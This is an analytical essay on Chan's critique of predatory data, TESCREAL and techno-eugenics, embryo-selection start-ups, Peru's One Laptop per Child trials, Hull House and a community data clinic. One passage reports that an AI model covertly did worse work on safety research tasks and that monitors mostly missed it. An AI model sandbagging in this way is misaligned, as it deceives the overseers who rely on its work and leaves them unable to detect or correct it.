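Chan also thinks that powerful people benefit from alarm. She describes "inflated cries of existential crisis" as an old way of justifying authoritarian practices and restoring a majority's dominance. She pairs the phrase with "xenophobic paranoia", and in her essay for Political Research Associates, the "existential threat" is immigration, as the government presents it when justifying systems such as ImmigrationOS. Although the phrase sounds like an attack on people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, extending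 her argument to them would require showing that their fears are inflated.

### TESCREAL and longtermism

Two people who do make that argument joined Chan at Data & Society's online event on 10 April 2025. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who studies the history and ethics of human extinction. Gebru complained that discussion had shifted from the people amassing power, exploiting the environment and stealing data to what a superintelligent machine might do. Torres called techno-eugenics an "existential threat" that was more probable, and a greater risk, than an asteroid hitting the Earth. Chan told the audience that they already had the tools for different conversations about technology, and urged them to "build other forms of solidarity".

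Torres's comparison with an asteroid sets a low bar. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million. Torres's remark is also in tension with Chan's warning about cries of existential crisis.

Gebru and Torres had set out their own theory in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which was on Data & Society's reading list for the event. The acronym, as Sirius spells it out in *TESCREALism*, covers seven movements:

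- Transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits through technology
- Extropianism, an optimistic version of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligent machines will transform the world
- Cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to intelligence spreading through space
- Rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning
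- Effective altruism, the attempt to find the ways of doing the most good
- Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and values, descend from eugenics, and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task. They think the race harms marginalised people now for the sake of an imagined utopia. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems properly.

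Some of the descent is easy to document. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (Crary, 2026) traces the later history through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who joined the extropians' email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. Crary complains that Ord and William MacAskill later developed longtermism without saying that the views behind it had circulated in Silicon Valley for decades. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among the possible dangers, though he thought genetic engineering would probably overtake them. The same people carried ideas from one movement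 to the next, which is stronger evidence of descent than a resemblance between the movements.

Gebru and Torres make the argument about longtermism. Chan doesn't mention longtermism in the published part of her conclusion or in her 2025 essay, and Belyaev doesn't list it among the subjects of Chan's book. Chan may mention it elsewhere, but appearing at an event with two of its critics doesn't show that she shares their argument.

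Longtermists reject the eugenics charge. In his January 2023 apology for a racist email he sent in the 1990s, Bostrom wrote that he did not support eugenics as the term is commonly understood. That wording leaves room for parents' genetic choices, which he has defended. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) objected that the acronym lumps together people who disagree and ignores left-wing hopes for technology. Hughes is not a neutral critic, since he used to run the World Transhumanist Association.

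An idea's origin doesn't refute it either. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. None of those premises concerns heredity or who should have children, and a critic has to show that one of them is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. ProPublica used logistic regression, a descendant of Galton's method, to expose racial disparities in COMPAS, and Galton's politics don't invalidate that result. Origins matter more in deciding how much weight to give a group's agreement. If people with similar backgrounds and the same funders all find an idea compelling, their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately.

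AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) offers a middle position. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention when capable existing models already need governing. This position keeps much of Gebru's criticism but doesn't depend on any claim about eugenics.

The behaviour of existing models is also a concern. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was framed as making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause.

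A drop of six percentage points is far less serious than human extinction. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But a company has a control problem if it can't reliably tell when its model is doing bad work without saying so, and people can worry about that without sharing transhumanists' view of the future. Gebru is right that talk of machines can distract from the people building them. In this case, though, the builders are responsible for behaviour they did not intend and had trouble detecting.

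### Paying for smarter children

Tech investors' interest in genetic selection supports Chan's idea of techno-eugenics better than the old email lists do. Mother Jones names Thiel, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin as backers of start-ups in the field. Thiel's Founders Fund led a $3.5 million investment round for the founder of Nucleus, which screens IVF embryos for hundreds of traits, including IQ, and advertises in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". Armstrong and Altman were among the investors who put $30 million into Preventive, which works on embryo editing and says it aims to prevent disease. The historian Emily Klancher Merchant told UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine that tech elites in particular are taking up embryo selection, and that many of them also promote pronatalism,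 the campaign for higher birth rates.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen connects this to fear of AI. He spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Thiel helped to fund, and concluded that nobody alive was clever enough to make advanced AI safe. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing embryos, in the hope that some of the resulting children would be clever enough. A child born in 2027 won't turn 20 until 2047, but Benson-Tilsen thinks there is time. He puts the chance of AI turning against humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent.

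Defenders of embryo selection reply that the Nazis used state power, whereas nobody forces parents to screen embryos. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, says there is no universal ideal, because parents want different things. The difference is important, because California sterilised people without giving them a choice, while Nucleus's customers choose to use its service. But some supporters have more than private choice in mind. Jonathan Anomaly, the communications director of the embryo-selection company Herasight, wrote a 2018 paper called "Defending Eugenics". In it he worried, much as Galton had, that successful women were having too few children and that this would harm "the gene pool".

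Torres stretches the term "eugenics" further in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), where "digital eugenics" means replacing humans with uploaded minds or autonomous AI. Galton wanted to improve the human population, so a plan to eliminate it needs a separate argument and probably a different name.

The products may do little to raise intelligence. Mother Jones cites a 2019 article in *Cell*, which calculated that choosing among five embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Nucleus says the science has advanced significantly since then. Even if it hasn't, companies can encourage people to rank children by predicted intelligence, as eugenicists did with much worse science. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and widely available. When Mother Jones asked him what would stop billionaire investors from taking it over, he called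 it "an interesting question I haven't thought that much about".

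## Community data as the alternative

Chan argued against a single technological future long before she wrote about eugenics. In *Networking Peripheries* (MIT Press, 2014), which came out of fieldwork in Peru, she attacks what she calls digital universalism, the belief that technology centres such as Silicon Valley or MIT work out a digital future that suits everyone. She told the media scholar Henry Jenkins in *Peru's Digital Futures* (2015) that people who believe this forget how hard companies work to promote their own plans and overlook what people elsewhere are already doing with computers.

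### Potters, coders and teachers

In Chulucanas, in northern Peru, potters worked in a tradition that Chan traces to pre-Columbian settlers. The state pushed them to take up intellectual property titles so that they could produce for export. One such title was the denomination of origin, which reserves a product's name for makers in one place. A review of the book *Networking Peripheries* (2017) puts this title at the centre of the case. By Chan's account, the policy devastated the family networks the potters had relied on, and they became distrustful and competed fiercely with each other. She told Jenkins that such reforms were "quite literally brutal".

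Chan gave Jenkins no figures for what the potters earned before and after, so some of them may have thought the change worthwhile. The case also suggests that local arrangements aren't always good, since a denomination of origin is a highly local legal instrument. In her account, the problem was that officials had already decided on export production and the potters had to fit in.

Her second group campaigned for free software, which anyone may inspect, change and share. In 2001 Peru was among the first countries to propose a law on using it in government offices. Neyder Achahuanco, an engineer from Puno in the southern Andes, joined the movement as a teenager by helping local schools and universities switch from Windows. He later worked on the Peruvian case best known to people who study educational technology.

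One Laptop per Child was a project launched from MIT to give poor children a cheap, sturdy computer called the XO. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Peru bought about 902,000 of them, more than any other country, at roughly $200 each. That comes to some $180 million before training or repairs. Nicholas Negroponte, the project's founder, saw no need to evaluate it. He told a development-bank forum in 2009, "There's only one question on the table and that's how to afford it."

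Chan's *Beyond Technological Fundamentalism* draws on interviews with about three dozen people between 2010 and 2012. Eleazar Mamani Pacho, who ran a school in an Aymara village, complained that nobody had consulted teachers, parents or community leaders before the laptops arrived. Puno's teachers and engineers organised their own workshops, which drew some 400 people in 2011, and began translating the software into Quechua and Aymara. Five of them founded a group called Escuelab Puno to help teachers use the laptops in class. Achahuanco said that putting an engineer in front of a room of silent teachers didn't work, because neither side wanted to become the other.

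In the second part of her interview with Jenkins, Chan advised the people at MIT to take local partners' expertise seriously. She recalled that, several years into the programme, respected lead engineers arrived in Andean villages expecting to pay by credit card.

### What the laptops did

Economists tested the laptops in two randomised trials that drew on the same pool of 956 poor rural primary schools. A lottery assigned 567 schools to receive laptops and 389 to go without. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 of the schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more at school and at home, but their maths and language scores did not improve. There was some inconclusive evidence of a gain in general cognitive skills.

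Fifteen months may be too short, since teachers need time to work out what a new tool is for. Cueto and colleagues therefore followed 531 other schools from the same pool for ten years, 296 with the laptops and 235 without. In their summary for the Cato Institute, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), they rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations on second-grade exams. A gain of that size would move an average pupil past about two classmates in a hundred. They also found no effect on whether pupils finished school or went to university. From 2011 the government gave some laptops to the comparison schools too, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

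It is less clear whether the laptops did harm. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by one percentage point, but VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) notes that this fall was barely significant at the 10 per cent level after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. The 2024 working paper's abstract reported that pupils with laptops were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. The published version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), drops that claim from its abstract and reports no significant effects on completion.

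A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools suggests why so little changed. Teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, which was supposed to last 40 hours, yet they were no better with computers than other teachers and used them only a little more in class. The children got better at using the XO, by 0.4 standard deviations, but those skills hardly carried over to other computers.

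The trials strongly support Chan's criticism of the programme and Achahuanco's remark about engineers and silent teachers, but they don't test Chan's alternative. Pacho's school had a reputation for using its laptops well, but nobody randomly assigned schools to work with Escuelab Puno, and keen teachers might have done well with any equipment. The trials also aren't evidence against every uniform programme. Cueto and colleagues cite a separate study of Peruvian schools that received internet access, where scores were 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations higher after five years. That study wasn't randomised, but its result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that centrally distributed technology fails.

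### An independent future

The "independent future" in the subtitle of *Predatory Data* is partly one in which places like Puno don't have to wait for instructions. In the excerpt from her conclusion, Chan pairs "independent" with "unprescribed", so she also means independence from the future that AI predicts as probable. In a 2020 interview carried by the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, she said the world needed a reset, but not a "salvation that someone else brings".

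Chan has two main ideas about how to build this alternative. The first is relational infrastructure, a term she uses in the title of her fourth chapter and for her research on feminist data collectives in Latin America. She extends the word "infrastructure" from cables and servers to lasting relations between those who gather data and the people the data describe. She thinks these relations take patience and "careful labor" to build. A researcher who expects to see the same neighbours next year has a reason to ask them before publishing, and they can say if the figures are wrong.

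The second idea is data pluralism, the principle that many methods, formats, tempos and local histories of data work should exist side by side. Chan draws on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who rejected the "god's eye view from nowhere", meaning knowledge presented as if it came from no standpoint. Chan wants people to look at data "from below" and to state their own standpoint.

Both ideas belong to the fifth tactic in Chan's concluding playbook, "Defending Improbable Worlds", in which she asks readers to value such worlds and support the varied data work that sustains them. Her examples are more helpful than the tactic itself, which gives few instructions. A council officer who agreed with all of it would still have to decide whom to survey and what to do when two local methods gave different answers.

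### Hull House

Chan's main historical example is Hull House, which Jane Addams and Ellen Gates Starr opened in a poor immigrant district of Chicago in 1889. It was a settlement house, where educated people lived among the poor and ran classes, clubs and campaigns. At the Data & Society event in 2025, she described it as "a pluralistic space for data solidarity", where immigrants and feminist researchers whom the universities wouldn't accept opposed Social Darwinism.

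The best-known result was *Hull-House Maps and Papers* (1895), whose data came from a government survey. Congress had ordered a study of slums in large cities, and Florence Kelley, who lived at Hull House, led the Chicago part. From April to July 1893, four federal agents went door to door with a printed list of questions. Before Kelley sent the completed forms to Washington, the Hull House residents copied out each person's nationality, wages and weeks without work. They used these to colour two maps, lot by lot, of an area of about a third of a square mile, much as Charles Booth had mapped poverty in London.

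Agnes Holbrook, who wrote the notes to the maps, explained how they handled wages. A labourer's weekly pay said little about his income if he was idle for part of the year, so they spread his earnings over all 52 weeks:

average weekly income = weekly wage × (52 − weeks without work) ÷ 52

A man who earned $9 a week but had no work for 13 weeks of the year therefore counted as earning $6.75 a week. They added up the earnings of everyone in the family and gave the total a colour, in bands from $5 a week or less to more than $20. The method made unemployment visible and recorded how much families depended on the wages of women and children.

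The nationality map looks more like the record-keeping Chan condemns. It sorted 18 nationalities into coloured groups for a federal inquiry that had labelled the area a slum before anyone visited a household. But Holbrook put American-born children of immigrants in the "English-speaking" group if they were over ten or went to a public school, so an Italian couple's daughter could change colour on the map by enrolling. Eugenicists would not have accepted a classification that set descent aside in this way. Black residents could not change group, since the map gave them a separate colour however long their families had been American.

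The people on the maps had little say in how they were studied. The government wrote the questions, many of which Holbrook conceded were impertinent, and the wage map marked the brothels. But two immigrants wrote chapters of the book about their own communities, Alessandro Mastro-Valerio on Chicago's Italians and Josefa Humpal Zeman on its Bohemians.

The most important reform came two years before the book and its maps appeared. In 1893, Illinois banned factory work for children under 14, limited women's factory work to eight hours a day and set up a factory inspectorate. Kelley's investigation of sweatshops had helped bring about the law, and the governor made her chief inspector. The state's supreme court struck down the eight-hour limit in 1895. Hull House residents went on to campaign for Illinois's juvenile court, founded in 1899, and Julia Lathrop, who wrote the book's chapter on county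 charities, became the first head of the federal Children's Bureau in 1912. The maps were one part of a long campaign by well-connected women, and it isn't known how much they contributed to the reforms.

Eugenics was also part of Hull House's world. In *Illiberal Reformers* (2016), the historian Thomas Leonard showed that many Progressive reformers defended labour laws and immigration controls on eugenic grounds, and in 1912 Addams herself wrote hopefully about the new science of eugenics. Yet Grace Abbott, another resident, campaigned against the literacy test that Congress imposed on immigrants in 1917. Hull House is a decent model of how to use data on behalf of poor people, but a weaker model of data work that they control. Its history also doesn't support a neat division between eugenicists and feminist reformers.

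### The Community Data Clinic

Chan's own attempt at an alternative is the Community Data Clinic at Illinois, where researchers and students work with local agencies. It was running by autumn 2019, when the doctoral student Jorge Rojas-Alvarez began co-leading a project with local organisations, according to Community Data Clinic's *Rojas-Alvarez receives Campus Public Engagement Award*. Its partners have included the Cunningham Township Supervisor's Office, which gives out emergency aid in Urbana, as well as the county's housing authority, mental health board and public health district.

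Rojas-Alvarez's project concerned 211, a phone line and directory that refers people to food, housing and other help. In UIUC School of Information Sciences' *Community Data Clinic partners with Champaign County social services* (2020), Danielle Chynoweth, the township supervisor, gave an example of what went wrong, in which a family spends time and money travelling to a food pantry and finds that it has recently closed. The clinic worked with 45 service providers, clients and other directories on a website where visitors can point out incorrect listings. The site has more than 1,000 services, according to Community Data Clinic's *Champaign County Resources*. The clinic doesn't report how many listings are correct compared with the old directory, which would be the obvious thing to measure.

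Its work on internet access began with a $50,000 state grant to find out who lacked computers and connections, and to help them. In September 2021 the Housing Authority of Champaign County (2021) announced that the partners had given out 100 laptops and internet hotspots. A survey of 500 low-income households and another 500 laptops and hotspots followed in 2022, according to McBeath's *Rooted in Innovation, Powered by Partnership* (2026).

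The clinic, too, started by handing out laptops, but its next steps were closer to Escuelab Puno's approach than to Negroponte's. People told the researchers that they worried about safety online, and one said that those on low incomes felt they "don't deserve" technology. The clinic responded with training led by people residents already knew. It wrote seven lessons with local organisations, on subjects such as health care, housing and cyberbullying. Community Data Clinic's *Broadband and Civic Empowerment* reports 18 participants at that stage. The clinic then trained "digital navigators" to teach the lessons inside those organisations, 39 of them in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Community Data Clinic's *Digital Navigators Training* reports that the clinic's partners pointed out more than 40 local resources that the researchers had missed, a small example of relationships improving data.

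In 2025 the navigators taught 36 people, all of whom received a device. The team interviewed trainers, trainees and staff that spring and used their answers to revise the lessons. But the clinic has published no evaluation of how the programme affected participants. McBeath, who writes for the state body that runs the funding scheme, counts sessions, devices and certificates. Such counts don't show whether anyone found a job or a doctor as a result, though the equivalent counts in Peru looked very good.

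If the clinic ran a trial with 36 people, teaching half and putting the others on a waiting list, it could reliably detect only an effect of nearly one standard deviation or more. That is more than twice the XO's effect on children's skill at using the XO. The 500 households of 2022 were a better opportunity. If half of them had received their laptops six months before the rest, a follow-up survey could have detected an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. One could fairly object to making poor families wait during a pandemic, but the first 100 laptops could not have reached everyone at once anyway.

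### Small projects and large systems

These projects can't replace large systems, and mostly don't try to. The clinic's directory improves on 211, which served 44 Illinois counties in 2020. The navigators teach Microsoft Office, and at least some of the laptops came from PCs for People, a national charity that refurbishes old machines. State money paid for much of the work.

Some questions also need large, uniform records. Cueto and colleagues could follow pupils for ten years only because Peru uses the same exams and school census everywhere. ProPublica's journalists needed thousands of matching court records to find the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. If every school or county kept data in its own way, as a strict pluralist might prefer, a government could fail people for years without anyone being able to prove it.

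Restraining large systems is more feasible, but it takes power as well as data. The Puno teachers had good criticisms of One Laptop per Child, but Peru still went from 400,000 laptops in 2009 to more than 800,000 by the end of 2012. Kelley did better because she could enforce a statute and take factory owners to court. Chan's best Peruvian example of successful resistance, which she described to Jenkins, is the defeat of a labour law aimed at young workers. It took nearly two months of unrest, with crowds in the streets and satire online. The protesters also depended on large systems, because they spread their satire on social media.

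Chan's answer on scale is to reject it as a measure of worth. Improbable worlds, she writes, defy "the metrics of scale" and are no less valuable for being unlikely. She sets slow relationship-building against the technology industry's hurry, and would rather have many projects that suit their places than one that grows to cover them all. Community Data Clinic's *Community Driven Projects & Courses* has a good phrase for this, data "scaled for local action". (The clinic isn't wholly immune to the other kind of scale. Its project pages list their achievements under the heading "Impacts by the #".)

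This is a persuasive defence of small projects. A project that enables 36 people to book a doctor's appointment online is not a failure just because it reached so few. The argument is less useful to an immigrant whose tax address may end up in an ImmigrationOS profile. A navigator can warn him about the risk, but only a court, a legislature or the agency itself can keep the address out.
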